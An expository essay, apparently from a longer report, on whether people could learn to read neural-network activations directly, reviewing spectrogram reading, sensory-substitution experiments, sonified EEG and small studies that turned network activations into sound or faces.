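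One of the five readers had more than 3,000 hours of experience and the others had between 300 and 700. All five had taught MIT's one-week course at least three times. Their first choices were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the context. Listeners with no phonetic training scored 85 to 97 per cent, but on a larger set of snippets. Lamel had deliberately given the readers a high share of snippets that listeners had misheard, so it is fairer to compare the two groups on the same snippets.

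| Context of the stop | Readers | Snippets | Readers, first choice | Readers, within two choices | Listeners, first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a syllable | 5 | 263 | 78% | 87% | 91% |
| Start of a syllable, after s or z | 2 | 102 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Before l, r or w (also "ch" and "j") | 1 | 51 | 73% | 77% | 86% |
| Later in a syllable | 3 | 153 | 73% | 88% | 83% |
| After a nasal, as in "nd" | 1 | 46 | 78% | 93% | 90% |

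The apparent tie after s or z is partly an artefact of the scoring. One of the two readers gave two equally ranked answers for more than half of the snippets, and Lamel counted these as correct if either answer was right. Two of the other rows depend on a single reader. Readers' scores also varied a lot, from 68 to 83 per cent at the start of a syllable.

On the ladder of tests, this is strong evidence of naming the input, because the snippets were new, the voices were varied and the alternatives were near misses. About 70 per cent of the readers' mistakes matched a mistake by at least one listener, which suggests that the readers used much the same information as the listeners. The readers were worse at telling where in the mouth the speaker had blocked the air. Lamel suspected that the spectrogram was partly the cause, and found two misread snippets in which a display modelled on human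 hearing showed the missing cue more clearly.

The readers also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. When they gave only one answer, it was right 85 per cent of the time, but when they gave alternatives, their first choice was right only 67.5 per cent of the time. Their confidence predicted their accuracy far better than Kahneman's had when he assessed officer candidates.

The transcription used to score answers was imperfect. All 29 listeners heard a t in a snippet transcribed as d, and the one spectrogram reader saw a t there too. Lamel scored these answers as errors, although the speaker may have said something closer to t.

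### Why learners miss the cues

Liberman's account suggests that beginners struggle because the eye divides a spectrogram into separate shapes, while the clue to one sound may be in the shape next to it. Gabrys tested this with simplified spectrograms drawn by a computer. Ten students had up to four one-hour sessions to learn six consonants and six vowels, and saw the correct answer after every attempt. The shapes for b and p differed in several ways, while those for t and k differed only in their number of dark patches. The shapes for d and g were identical, and the only reliable clue was that the formants of a neighbouring vowel pinched together next to a g.

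Of the ten students, nine learned to distinguish b from p, six learned t from k, and only two learned d from g. Eight noticed the clue, mentioning something odd about the vowel's formants, but several tried to use it to identify the vowel rather than the consonant.

In a second experiment, 48 students gave one answer for the whole picture instead of one for each sound. The bend in the formants was just as easy to learn in the neighbouring shape as in the same one. A less noticeable clue, the number of dark patches, remained difficult. Of the 29 students who had to combine it with the neighbouring shape, 11 learned neither of the intended distinctions, compared with 1 of the other 19. Gabrys concluded that people search within one object first, and that a striking clue can overcome this habit but a faint one often can't.

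Any picture of raw activations will contain accidental shapes, and a feature spread over thousands of numbers won't match any of them, which makes the feature hard to learn to see. Telling learners where to look helps. Once Zue had worked out the important cues, he could teach others to read spectrograms with about 40 hours of practice instead of 2,000. The weights of a linear probe could guide a reader of activations in a similar way, but the reader would have to look at thousands of places at once.

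### Turning the skill into rules

Lamel also tried to write the skill down as rules, drawing on recorded reading sessions, the readers' markings on their test pictures and a discussion of every mistake with the reader who had made it. One rule is that a long delay before the vocal cords vibrate is strong evidence for p, t or k. A program combined these rules and kept a score for each candidate sound. It could not take the spectrogram as input, so a person had to answer questions such as whether the burst was weak compared with the vowel.

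The program's first choice was right for 88 per cent of the 94 snippets that every listener and reader had identified correctly. It made 23 mistakes on 80 harder snippets. Lamel put its overall accuracy about 5 per cent below that of the human readers, even though a person looked at the spectrograms for it.

Writing the rules was much harder than Lamel had expected, mainly because there seemed to be "much more happening in our visual system" and in readers' thinking than they could express. This was clearest when cues conflicted. A reader might think a burst looked so much like a k that they were willing to ignore formants that didn't fit, whereas the program rarely ignored any cue. Lamel couldn't write a rule for this because she didn't understand when readers did it.

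In a test on 100 stops, the program's error rate rose from 15 to 27 per cent when Lamel gave every rule the same strength, but small random changes to the scores made little difference. Readers evidently had a rough sense of how much weight to give each cue.

The readers therefore had some tacit knowledge, but it was limited. They could explain most of their decisions and teach much of the skill, and some of the program's shortfall may be due to rules that nobody had thought of yet.

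### Knowing how the signal is made

Spectrogram readers can often explain why a cue looks the way it does. Closing the lips for a p or b lowers the formants, as the physics of resonating tubes predicts. Readers can also make the sound themselves and feel where their tongue is, and they know which combinations of sounds English allows. Familiarity with the language matters even to people who work by ear. Lamel cites an experiment by Shockey and Reddy in which phoneticians transcribed unfamiliar languages less consistently than familiar ones.

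*A computer-based course in spectrogram reading* (Carmell, Hosom and Cole) describes a 1999 course with about 5,000 recordings, arranged with the easiest sounds first. Students could record their own speech, listen to any part of a recording and watch the tongue move inside a semi-transparent animated face. The goal was 80 per cent accuracy with two choices for each sound, on short, clearly spoken recordings.

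Students learning to read activations would never have produced an activation vector, would not know which patterns were impossible, and would have no equivalent of the vocal tract to explain why a feature looks the way it does. Zue spent thousands of hours working out how a language he already knew appears in spectrograms, so the first person to read a network's activations might well need longer.

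## Training experiments with unfamiliar signals

Victor Zue took years to learn to read spectrograms. Most experiments on learning an unfamiliar signal last only a few hours, but the experimenters choose the code, the feedback and the test, so they can more easily see what makes a signal learnable. Many of these experiments involve sensory substitution, which uses one sense to deliver information usually received through another.

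### Pictures on the back

In 1969, the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described a dental chair with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrators in its back. Each one vibrated when its part of a television camera's view was bright. According to extracts from the report in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*, six blind people who had trained extensively in the chair said that what they sensed seemed to come from in front of the camera, not from the vibrators.

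A year later, White, Saunders and colleagues reported in *Seeing with the skin* that they had tested the chair on 30 blind and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people, though not everyone took every test. In one test, people had to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Correction after errors | Control of the camera | Result |
|---|---|---|
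| No | No | Near chance after 60 trials |
| Yes | No | 60% after 54 trials, at about 6 seconds an answer |
| Yes | Yes | 100% in the third block of 18 trials, at a second or less |

Correction helped, and control of the camera helped even more. No group controlled the camera without receiving correction, so the comparison can't show whether exploring alone would have been enough.

Six experienced blind users, with 15 to 40 hours in the chair, could judge whether stripes were vertical or horizontal while hardly moving the camera. They took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 for sighted people who saw the same 400 points on a screen. The two groups together made one mistake in 480 judgements. It was harder to tell which of four ways a checkerboard was tilting, a task where guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The blind users moved the camera every time and were right 83 per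 cent of the time, taking 8.4 seconds, while the sighted group was right 97 per cent of the time and took 2.8 seconds.

Seven people who had been blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours in the chair and learned about 25 objects, such as a telephone and a coffee cup. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify at first, but often took less than 10 seconds by its fifth appearance. One of them, a psychologist, had taught students for years that objects look larger as they come closer, but he first experienced this in the chair. White and colleagues describe it as an "aha" moment.

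Instead of moving a camera, a reader of activations could change a word in the input and see how the activations change. This would give the reader active control and show which changes in the display occur together. It might not work as well as moving the camera did, because moving a camera shifts an image smoothly, whereas changing one word can change every number in a vector.

### Pictures as sound

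The vOICe, whose capitals stand for "Oh, I see", converts pictures into sound. It is roughly a spectrogram in reverse, since it treats a picture as if it were a spectrogram and plays it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Listen to the Image*, describe the standard mapping:

1. The program scans a grey image from left to right in 1.05 seconds, so a pixel's horizontal position determines when it sounds.
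2. Its height determines its pitch, with the highest pitch at the top.
3. Its brightness determines its loudness.

A bright dot at the top left becomes a short, high beep at the start of the scan. A line that climbs to the right becomes a rising tone, and a vertical line becomes a burst of many pitches at once. The outline of a square becomes a burst, then two steady tones together, then another burst.

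Peter Meijer, the Dutch physicist who invented the system, kept its mapping from images to sound simple. He argued in *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (1992) that this lowers "the risk of accidentally filtering out important clues", and that a cleverer code without redundancy might be much harder to learn. The same argument could support showing people a network's raw activations, but neighbouring activations aren't related the way neighbouring pixels are.

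The choice of mapping seems to matter less than having a consistent one. *Learning visual-to-auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image-to-sound mapping* randomly assigned 60 sighted adults to the standard mapping, an inverted one or a control that used a single tone. Within 30 minutes, both groups with a structured mapping had learned it well enough to recognise new black-and-white images, and they outperformed the control group. The researchers found no difference between the standard and inverted mappings in accuracy or speed. With 60 people in three groups, they could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that people can learn a code quickly even if it feels less natural than matching high pitch to high position.

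How much people understand without training depends on the task. *Auditory Sensory Substitution is Intuitive and Automatic with Texture Stimuli* asked people to match sounds from The vOICe to textures, where guessing would score 33 per cent. For bars of different thickness, four untrained sighted people scored 79 per cent. Four blind people scored 46 per cent before training, which was not significantly above chance, and 65 per cent after it. *Sensory Substitution* tested 18 students on six simple shapes and included two days of training, because without it they would have been "completely confused and helpless". Listeners can pick up the overall character of a texture at once, but to recognise a shape they have to work out where each part is.

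Learning to perceive finer detail takes much longer. In *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, people who were blind from birth had an average of 73 hours of one-to-one training, mostly in weekly two-hour sessions. The magazine Proto (2015) reports that more than half of the eight people reached 20/360 on a standard eye chart, which moved them from "blind" to "low vision" in the World Health Organization's classification.

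Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, used a different device at Georgetown University. Its head-mounted camera has 64 pixels, each with its own pitch, and users explore a picture by moving their heads. Six blind and ten blindfolded sighted people had ten one-hour sessions to learn schematic faces, houses and geometric shapes, three of each. By the end, every participant could identify them with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Guessing among all nine would score 11 per cent, or 33 per cent if the participant already knew the category.

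For the brain scans that followed, Plaza and colleagues recorded two soundtracks for each drawing by scanning it in two orders. Listeners had to say whether two sounds came from the same drawing, and because the orders differed, they couldn't do this by matching the sounds themselves. A test of people who read activations could likewise show the same input in two layouts. In all six blind people, a brain area that normally responds to faces was more active for the face sounds than for the house sounds. The sighted listeners showed no significant difference there, although they had learned the drawings just as well.

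Some users say they really see. Pat Fletcher, who lost her sight in an industrial accident, told Proto that The vOICe lets her see her surroundings in shades of grey. When researchers disrupted her visual cortex with magnetic pulses, she became much worse at identifying objects and letters with the device. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* is more cautious. It cites experiments in which researchers stimulated the visual cortex of people trained to use a device that stimulates the tongue, and some of them felt a tingle on the tongue but saw nothing. For reading a signal, accuracy matters more than whether the experience resembles sight.

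Designers can also compare codes without training so many people. Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to reconstruct images from the sounds of The vOICe, and tried changes such as a longer scan of two seconds. The networks' results under different codes agreed closely with those of human listeners. A similar test could rule out poor displays of activations early, although a network might use cues that a person can't perceive.

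### Speech through the skin

Several research groups have tried to convey speech through vibrations on the arm. Some of their codes follow the sound, for instance by assigning different frequencies to different vibrators. Others use a fixed vibration pattern for each letter or phoneme, much like Morse code.

People learn small sets of fixed patterns quickly. The first three rows below are results that *Learning to Feel Words* collects from other experiments, and the last two are from *A comparative study of phoneme and word based learning of English words*. The last column assumes that someone guesses among all the items in the row.

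| What people learned | People | Practice | Score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine patterns with meanings | 12 | 45 minutes | Nearly 80% | 11% |
| 26 letters | 24 | 30 minutes, including digits | 85.9% | 4% |
| Ten digits | 24 | 30 minutes, including letters | 88.6% | 10% |
| 100 words, through their phonemes | 12 | 100 minutes | Over 90% for the best learners | 1% |
| 100 words, as whole patterns | 12 | 100 minutes | Over 90% for the best learners | 1% |

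Individual learners differed widely in the two experiments with 100 words. Learning the phonemes first produced more consistent progress than learning whole words from the first day.

Damera, Malone and colleagues at Georgetown compared two ways of coding speech as vibrations in *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems* (2023). They trained 20 adults with normal hearing to recognise 60 spoken words as vibrations. Ten felt patterns that followed the rhythm and flow of the original speech, and the other ten felt a sequence of patterns, one for each phoneme. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Understanding How to Best Transform Speech into Tactile Vibrations* (2023) compares the phoneme-based code to Morse and notes that Facebook paid for part of the research.

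Both groups learned the words equally well. In the group with the speech-like code, brain scans before and after training showed that the vibrations had come to activate areas that process heard speech, and that these areas had become more closely connected with those for touch. The other group showed neither change. In an earlier version of the paper, Damera, Malone and colleagues (2021) suggest that this group had learned by association, much as people memorise pairs of words in a foreign language.

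The experiment shows that people can learn 60 items without a code that matches one the brain already uses. This is mildly encouraging for reading activations, since no brain area is already trained to process Llama's residual stream. It also suggests that trainees would learn by association, which becomes laborious with thousands of items. The speech-like code might still be less tiring or work better with a larger vocabulary, but the experiment doesn't show either.

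*Efficient evaluation of coding strategies for transcutaneous language communication* compared three codes for presenting speech through the skin. Two were based on the frequencies in the speech, and the third was learned by an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a code of its own. Ten people felt pairs of words and judged whether the words differed. They missed significantly more differences with the autoencoder's code than with either of the others. The sample was small and the task tested only the lowest level of reading, telling two states apart, but a code that is efficient for a network may work poorly on the skin.

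In a second experiment, 16 people were assigned either one of the frequency codes or a phoneme code and trained with a video game. The phoneme group did better at every stage and remembered more words. Phonemes are a human analysis of speech, so the learners started with much of the work of finding the meaningful units already done.

### Seizures by ear

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some intensive care patients have seizures with no visible signs, and finding these normally requires a specialist to read the EEG. Sonification, which turns data into non-speech sound, might let other staff check for these seizures.

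Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting silent seizures by their sound*, used EEG signals to vary the pitch, loudness and tone of a synthetic voice. The voice is fairly steady when there is no seizure and wavers strongly and rhythmically during one. After a four-minute training video, 34 medical students and 30 nurses judged 84 clips, each 15 seconds long. Seven of the clips contained seizures, 25 contained rhythmic patterns that resemble seizures, and 52 contained neither.

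The students detected 98 per cent of the seizures and the nurses 95 per cent, but both groups also labelled about a third of the other clips as seizures. Labelling a third of all clips as seizures at random would catch only a third of the seizures, so both groups did far better than chance. The average student would have flagged about 33 clips, only 7 of which contained seizures. Most of the false alarms were clips that resembled seizures, and the students correctly dismissed 85 per cent of the clips that didn't resemble them.

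Twelve doctors with EEG training looked at the original traces and detected 86 per cent of the seizures, with false alarms on 13 per cent of the other clips. This does not mean that the students were better at finding seizures, because the two groups were tested differently. The doctors had to choose from a list of specific findings. The students listened to one channel from each side of the head, and Parvizi and colleagues counted a clip as a seizure if a student identified one on either side, which raises both hits and false alarms. When students looked at the traces, they found only 76 per cent of the seizures. The sound probably helped, but the video explaining what to listen for may have helped too.

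The study also used only seven seizure clips, which the researchers had chosen as representative. Karon reports in *Sonified EEG could be useful triage tool* that Parvizi and another of the researchers invented the method and co-founded a company that licensed it.

Sonified seizures aren't always obvious to untrained listeners. *Rapidly Learned Identification of Epileptic Seizures from Sonified EEG* (Loui, Koplin-Green and colleagues, 2014) used a different way of turning EEGs into sound. Listeners who had heard no examples performed at chance, but they learned to recognise seizures in a short training session. A seizure changes the rhythm of a signal over time, which people hear well. A single activation vector has no rhythm, although a program could play the vectors for successive words in a text as a sequence.

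### Combining several dimensions

A person can learn to recognize the sound of a seizure mostly from one feature, its strong rhythm, whereas a property of a network's activations is more likely to depend on many numbers at once.

The psychologists Gregory Ashby and Todd Maddox have studied a simple version of this problem. In a typical experiment, people sort discs that differ in the width and tilt of their stripes into two categories, so guessing scores 50 per cent. If wide stripes belong to category A and narrow ones to B, people can find and state the rule. In the harder version, the category depends on a weighted sum of width and tilt. No natural sentence describes this rule, because width and tilt have no common unit, but many people still learn to sort the discs fairly well over hundreds of trials.

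Learning of this kind depends on how people are trained. Delaying feedback by even 2.5 seconds impairs it, but doesn't impair the learning of rules that people can put into words. People also learn more by giving an answer and then finding out whether it was right than by looking at labelled examples. Without feedback, they tend to use a rule based on one dimension. Psychologists disagree about whether the two kinds of category involve separate learning systems in the brain, but that matters less here than how to train people.

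Quintin Pope's side-by-side training relies on labelled examples. These experiments suggest that the learner should instead guess from the pattern alone, then get the answer immediately. Most of the experiments involve combining only two dimensions, so they aren't evidence that practice would let someone weigh up 3,584 numbers.

Michael Ambinder and colleagues (2009) tested whether people can develop an intuition for four-dimensional space. Participants with a basic knowledge of geometry viewed line segments in virtual reality and judged their lengths and the angles between them. If a segment's three-dimensional projection is 3 units long and the segment extends 4 units in the fourth dimension, its true length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but someone who ignored the fourth dimension would answer 3.

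The participants' judgements used both parts, after little exposure to the task and without feedback. They seemed to rely on visual imagery rather than algebra, although Ambinder and colleagues described the underlying representations as primitive and short-lived. So people are not strictly limited to three dimensions. But a fourth dimension has the same geometry as the three familiar ones, and going from three to four is a far smaller step than going to thousands.

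### New items and larger alphabets

A trained reader would have to understand activations they had never seen before. Some skills in these experiments carried over to new items. Learners in the mapping experiment recognised new images within half an hour, and users of the vibrating chair identified new objects faster and faster as they learned more of them. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Congenitally blind adults can learn to identify face-shapes via auditory sensory substitution*, taught cartoon faces to expert users of a device that turns images into sound, and found that some learned features carried over.

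*Vibrotactile Speech Communication* provides the clearest numbers. Its three participants already knew vibration patterns for 39 phonemes and 500 words, most of which had two or three phonemes. After practising 100 longer words for ten days, they recognised 80.2 per cent of those words and 72.3 per cent of 100 new words of the same length. Three experienced people are a very small sample, but the drop was modest. They did much better with new words than the *Visible Speech* trainees, whose known words didn't help them learn new ones.

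New words were easier for these three people because they consisted of familiar patterns in a new order. Activations also combine a limited set of parts, at least if they are sums of feature directions. But a vector presents all its parts at once, which is like feeling every phoneme of a word at the same moment on the same patch of skin. A sparse autoencoder could separate the parts, and the features in its dictionary could then serve as the phonemes.

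In one set of experiments, people took one to four hours to learn to recognise patterns for 39 phonemes with 86 per cent accuracy. At that rate, learning an alphabet of 16,000 dictionary entries would take between 400 and 1,600 hours. It could take less time if related entries had related patterns, or much more if the patterns became hard to tell apart. It would be more realistic to start with a few dozen entries that matter for one question.

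### Outside the laboratory

Despite half a century of promising experiments, few blind people use sensory substitution in daily life. Bach-y-Rita recalls in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that his later users could catch a ball as it rolled across a table, but adoption was slow. *Sensory aids for the blind* (1970) already described the images as too coarse and American research as small and poorly coordinated. Devices that convey speech through the skin have had a similar history, mostly supplementing lip-reading.

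Better hardware has not removed the need for practice. The psychologist Michael Proulx told Proto that learning The vOICe is "like being dropped into Moscow and told to learn Russian". The device also uses hearing, which blind people need for other things. New Atlas' *Video-to-sound tech allows blind people to recognize faces* adds that AI systems can now describe a scene in ordinary language, which is easier to use than a stream of tones. Reading activations would face similar competition from verbalisers.

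Sonified EEG has had more success, though it conveys far less detail. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a trial with 34 intensive-care patients, in which doctors without epilepsy training listened to sonified EEG from each side of the brain for 30 seconds. After listening, they identified all the patients who were having silent seizures, none of whom they had suspected before, and raised fewer false alarms. The sound influenced treatment in 40 per cent of cases. The perfect detection rate is uncertain because the trial had so few patients, and listeners can mistake rhythmic movements for seizures.

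People can learn to use sonified EEG in minutes, and it lets them answer one urgent question without waiting for a specialist. In a study of several North American hospitals, the first specialist reading of an emergency EEG took about three hours on average. Training people to read activations would not save time in this way if a probe could do the job.

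## Experiments that gave people a network's own activations

The training experiments described so far used signals from cameras, microphones and electrodes. A few researchers have used a neural network's activations. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether people can learn to read activations, but they are small, and none comes close to the 2,000 hours Victor Zue spent on spectrograms.

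### A skin-cancer classifier as sound

A team that included researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Tel Aviv University trained a network to classify magnified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network computes its classification from a weighted sum of the activations of the 1,024 units in its penultimate layer. The team turned these activations into sound, hoping doctors could learn to diagnose by ear, much as they do with a stethoscope.

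Winters, Kalra and Walker (2019), in *Hearing Artificial Intelligence*, tested three sound designs on seven listeners. One played the raw activations, another reduced a whole layer to a single score, and a third grouped the activations into clusters and played those.

Walker, Rehg and colleagues (2019) describe a cluster design in more detail in *Dermoscopy diagnosis of cancerous lesions utilizing dual deep learning algorithms*. It uses k-means, an algorithm that puts each point into the group with the nearest average. The result depends on the starting points, so the researchers ran it from 100 random starts and kept the grouping with the lowest error. Each cluster had its own pitch, while loudness, timbre and duration carried further information, including an "alert" for malignancy. The sound was meant to show how a new lesion compared with groups of lesions already in the database. This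 is a little like showing how far a new input lies from a dozen familiar ones, which might also work across different networks.

Listeners did worst with the raw activations. If each of the 1,024 units had its own pitch, every semitone of the audible range would contain eight or nine tones. *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (Tóth, 2019) explains that when two tones of similar pitch sound together, the lower one tends to mask the higher one, sometimes completely. A property that depends on small changes in hundreds of units would barely change what listeners hear.

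Yet listeners showed some learning only with the raw design. That is encouraging, but seven people are too few to rely on, and people who start badly have the most room to improve. The single score leaves little to learn because it only conveys the classifier's output, which would be easier to read as a number on a screen.

Winters and colleagues advised designers to keep to 10 to 15 dimensions. If each dimension showed one unit, the display would leave out more than 98 per cent of the layer's units, so in practice a program has to combine units before anyone listens. The advice therefore favours a processed display over raw activations.

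All three designs tested the lowest level of reading, which is telling two states apart. The network had been trained to separate the same two states, so its last step already made the distinction that the listener was asked to make.

### Who judged the sounds in the clinic

Walker and colleagues then tested the system on 63 suspicious lesions that a dermatologist had already decided to remove. A phone app returned the classifier's verdict within eight seconds and had buttons to play the sound. The results don't show whether doctors can diagnose by ear, because the researchers didn't test this. They write that it had worked during development, but that clinics were too noisy for it, so they made listening optional.

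They evaluated the sounds in three other ways. A second neural network analysed the sound files, image software measured the area of each sound's spectrogram, and a human expert inspected the spectrograms using two rules. The expert called a lesion malignant if its spectrogram had components above 3,000 Hz, at least four spikes from a saw-tooth wave, or both. The designers had used a saw-tooth wave for images that the classifier classified as malignant, so the second rule partly recovered the classifier's output from the spectrogram.

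| Method | Malignant lesions flagged (of 28) | Benign lesions flagged (of 35) | Correct verdicts (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 14 | 3 | 46 |
| Person with two rules | 24 | 11 | 48 |

The person caught many more of the malignant lesions but also raised more false alarms, so the number of correct verdicts hardly changed. Lowering the classifier's threshold for calling a lesion malignant might have had a similar effect. Only 13 of the 28 lesions counted as malignant were cancers. The rest were abnormal moles, which the researchers included because they can be hard to distinguish from melanoma. The researchers also seem to have chosen the two rules after examining the spectrograms of these same lesions, which would make the rules look more accurate than they are.

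The paper's abstract reports that the clinical study detected 86 per cent of malignant lesions and correctly cleared 91 per cent of benign ones. The first figure comes from the person with the rules and the second from the classifier, and no way of combining their verdicts could have achieved both. To catch 24 malignant lesions (86 per cent), a doctor would have to trust the spectrogram on at least ten that the classifier had cleared. Trusting it whenever the two disagreed in this way would also flag at least eight benign lesions, but the 91 per cent figure allows only three.

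An earlier laboratory study used 482 photographs from the database on which the team had built the classifier. Walker and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The classifier scored 0.976, and a second network that looked at the spectrograms scored 0.988. A sound computed from activations cannot contain more information about the lesion than the activations do, so any improvement must come from the extra processing and training.

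A company called Bostel Technologies funded the work. Walker and two other authors held shares in Bostel, and Winters and Kalra were paid consultants.

Dascalu, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis*, removed the need for a listener by merging the classifier with a network that analysed the sound. The combined system detected 95.5 per cent of 132 skin cancers in magnified photographs, but flagged 14 of 33 benign lesions.

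### Faces as speech-like sound

Face-recognition networks provide a reliable measure of similarity, which most hidden layers lack. FaceNet, for example, turns a photograph into an embedding of 128 numbers and is trained to put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. In *Deep Sensory Substitution*, Port, Kim and Patel (2020) tried to make those distances audible.

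They trained a second network, the generator, to turn each embedding into about one second of sound. One part of the training encouraged it to produce sounds that another network could not distinguish from recorded English speech. The researchers chose speech because they thought people might be especially sensitive to it and remember it better. Another part encouraged the generator to keep the distances between sounds in proportion to the distances between faces. For a batch of N faces, this part minimises

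L = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ |d(xᵢ, xⱼ)/d̄ − s(yᵢ, yⱼ)/s̄|,

where the sum covers each pair once. Here d is the distance between two face embeddings, s is the distance between the corresponding sounds, and d̄ and s̄ are the averages over the batch. Dividing by the averages makes only the proportions matter.

Suppose the embeddings of two sisters, Ann and Bea, are 0.6 apart, and Cleo's is 1.2 from each of them. The average distance is 1. If Ann's and Bea's sounds are 120 apart and Cleo's is 240 from each, the average is 200. Dividing the sound distances by 200 gives 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2 again, so the loss is zero. If all three sounds are instead 200 apart, each ratio is 1 and the loss is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2)/6, or about 0.13. To reduce it, the generator would have to make the sisters' sounds more alike.

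The formula specifies how far apart the sounds for different faces should be, but not which sound each face should have. A different set of sounds with the same distances would do equally well. Training the generator again could therefore produce a new code, and a listener who had memorised individual sounds would have to start over.

Port and colleagues made two versions. One measured the distance between sounds using a spectrogram that spaces frequencies roughly as people hear them, and the other compared the sound waves directly. The baseline was a generator trained without the distance rule.

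Twenty-one students and alumni each completed one version of the listening test. They were given three reference clips, made from photographs of three different people, and had to decide which reference each of eight further clips most resembled. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Their only preparation was a demonstration in which the experimenter sorted three clips. Participants also took a short memory test, in which they heard one of the three references and had to pick it out about half a minute later.

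| Version | Correlation between face and sound distances | Listeners | Correct | Remembered the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance as people hear it | 0.99 | 9 | 67% | 7 of 9 |
| Distance between sound waves | 0.99 | 6 | 67% | 6 of 6 |
| No distance rule | 0.09 | 6 | 57% | 6 of 6 |

Listeners clearly did better than chance with all three versions, but it is unclear whether the distance rule helped. Six people judged eight clips each, so the gap between 57 and 67 per cent is about five of 48 answers, which could easily be luck. The baseline probably did fairly well because networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs even without a rule that requires it.

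The listeners also had easier material than they would meet in practice. Port and colleagues generated the tests at random but discarded about 68 per cent of them because the embeddings of the three people were not cleanly separated. They did this to avoid blaming the sounds for the face network's mistakes, which is reasonable if the question is whether the sounds preserve information. But people using the sounds in practice would also hear faces whose embeddings the network separates poorly, and they would probably score lower on those.

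A computer program extracted far more from the sounds than the listeners did. Port and colleagues had it assign each sound to the person whose average sound was nearest. With the version based on human hearing, its answers matched those it got from the original embeddings 99 per cent of the time. The program's task differed from the listeners', so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, most of the information must have been in the sound, and untrained listeners missed some of it.

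At the settings used in the test, the clips resembled garbled, noisy speech. When Port and colleagues increased the weight on the rule that made the generator preserve distances, the sounds turned into a chorus and eventually into pure noise that was hard to tell apart by ear. A display can therefore preserve distances accurately and still be useless to a listener. The usual measures of distance between sounds don't fully capture what people notice.

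This experiment gets closer to raw activations than the clusters did, because the generator receives all 128 numbers. But it reaches only the first rung on the ladder of tests. Listeners had to judge whether two sounds were alike, which they could have done without knowing that the sounds came from faces. Port and colleagues expected a practical system to take significant time to learn, but they didn't train anyone to use theirs.

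### A blindfolded inventor

Viktor Tóth trained himself on sounds generated from a network's compressed code. For a master's thesis at Aalto University, supervised by Lauri Parkkonen, he built an autoencoder that compresses the outline of an image into settings for a sound synthesiser. The settings control the pitch, loudness and direction of a few overlapping tones, and a decoder redraws the image from the same settings.

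Tóth added three rules to make the code easier to learn: objects higher in the image should have a higher pitch, objects further to the right should sound further to the right, and larger objects should be louder. The trained models followed the first two rules clearly, but the link between size and loudness was negligible. The system takes about a second to play an image of a hand. It plays the simpler images of objects on a table in half a second, roughly half the time The vOICe takes to scan an image.

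One kind of decoder received the synthesiser's settings directly, and the other worked from the sound itself, with the option of simulating the limits of human hearing. The second kind trained far more slowly and learned to show where a hand was, but not its fingers. Tóth therefore used the first kind in his experiments, although it could rely on differences in the settings that a person might not hear. This problem would affect any attempt to let a network design its own display, and it may help explain why an autoencoder's code for speech on the skin did worse than simpler codes.

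Tóth wore a blindfold for five days and trained for about five hours in total, holding up a hand to the camera and listening to how the sound changed. He had not looked beforehand at how the model converted images into sound, because a blind user could not have done so. He was then tested on someone else's hand in five postures, guessing until he got each one right. Port and colleagues mention 15 postures, but that was the number in the training images, not the test. Someone guessing at random without repeating an answer would need three guesses on average. Tóth needed significantly fewer over 84 trials, but the thesis does not report what percentage of his first guesses were correct.

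This type of autoencoder adds random noise to its code during training, and Tóth had been unable to switch the noise off for the experiment. The same image sounded slightly different every time, which made the code harder to learn. But the model also produced a high "ting" when something like a hand was in view, and this unplanned cue helped him.

In a second experiment, Tóth used sound to tell whether a beer can or a gear was on a table, and then reached for it. After two hours of training he identified 73 per cent of the objects. The control used sounds of the same general kind from the model trained on hands, which had not learned to encode these objects. With those sounds he identified 45 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. His reaches were also less accurate with the control sounds, with an average score of 1.4 out of 3 compared with 2.15.

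In these tests the participant reached the second rung, naming the input, but with only five possible answers in one case and two in the other. The only participant was the inventor, who had a strong reason to persist. The code was also meant to be heard, whereas a language model's activations develop because they help it predict text, so nothing in its training makes them easier for a person to perceive.

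### Spoken words as faces

*AudioViewer* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) converts sound into pictures. An audio network compresses a fifth of a second of speech into a code of 256 numbers. Another network translates this into a code for an image generator, which draws a realistic face. As someone speaks, the face changes smoothly into other faces. The faces represent only the sound, not how the speaker looks or moves.

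In 1973, the statistician Herman Chernoff introduced the idea of using faces to display data. People are extremely good at telling faces apart, so these displays use a skill that viewers already have. Song and colleagues compared their display with spectrograms, an animated face whose lips moved in time with the speech, and a version that drew handwritten digits. Sixty untrained people answered questions about which pictures showed the same sound.

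| Display | Match one of two to a reference (guessing: 50%) | Sort four into pairs (guessing: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| Moving lips | 65.6% | 39.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 77.4% | 80.8% |
| Faces, low resolution | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Faces, high resolution | 87.9% | 85.7% |

In a separate experiment, nine people learned to recognise the four words "that", "there", "potatoes" and "shellfish" from both displays. Each word came from four recordings by different speakers, and participants saw the right answer after every attempt. By the end of 16 rounds, they were right 87.0 per cent of the time with faces and 57.8 per cent with spectrograms, where guessing would give 25 per cent. "That" and "there", which sound similar, remained somewhat hard to tell apart.

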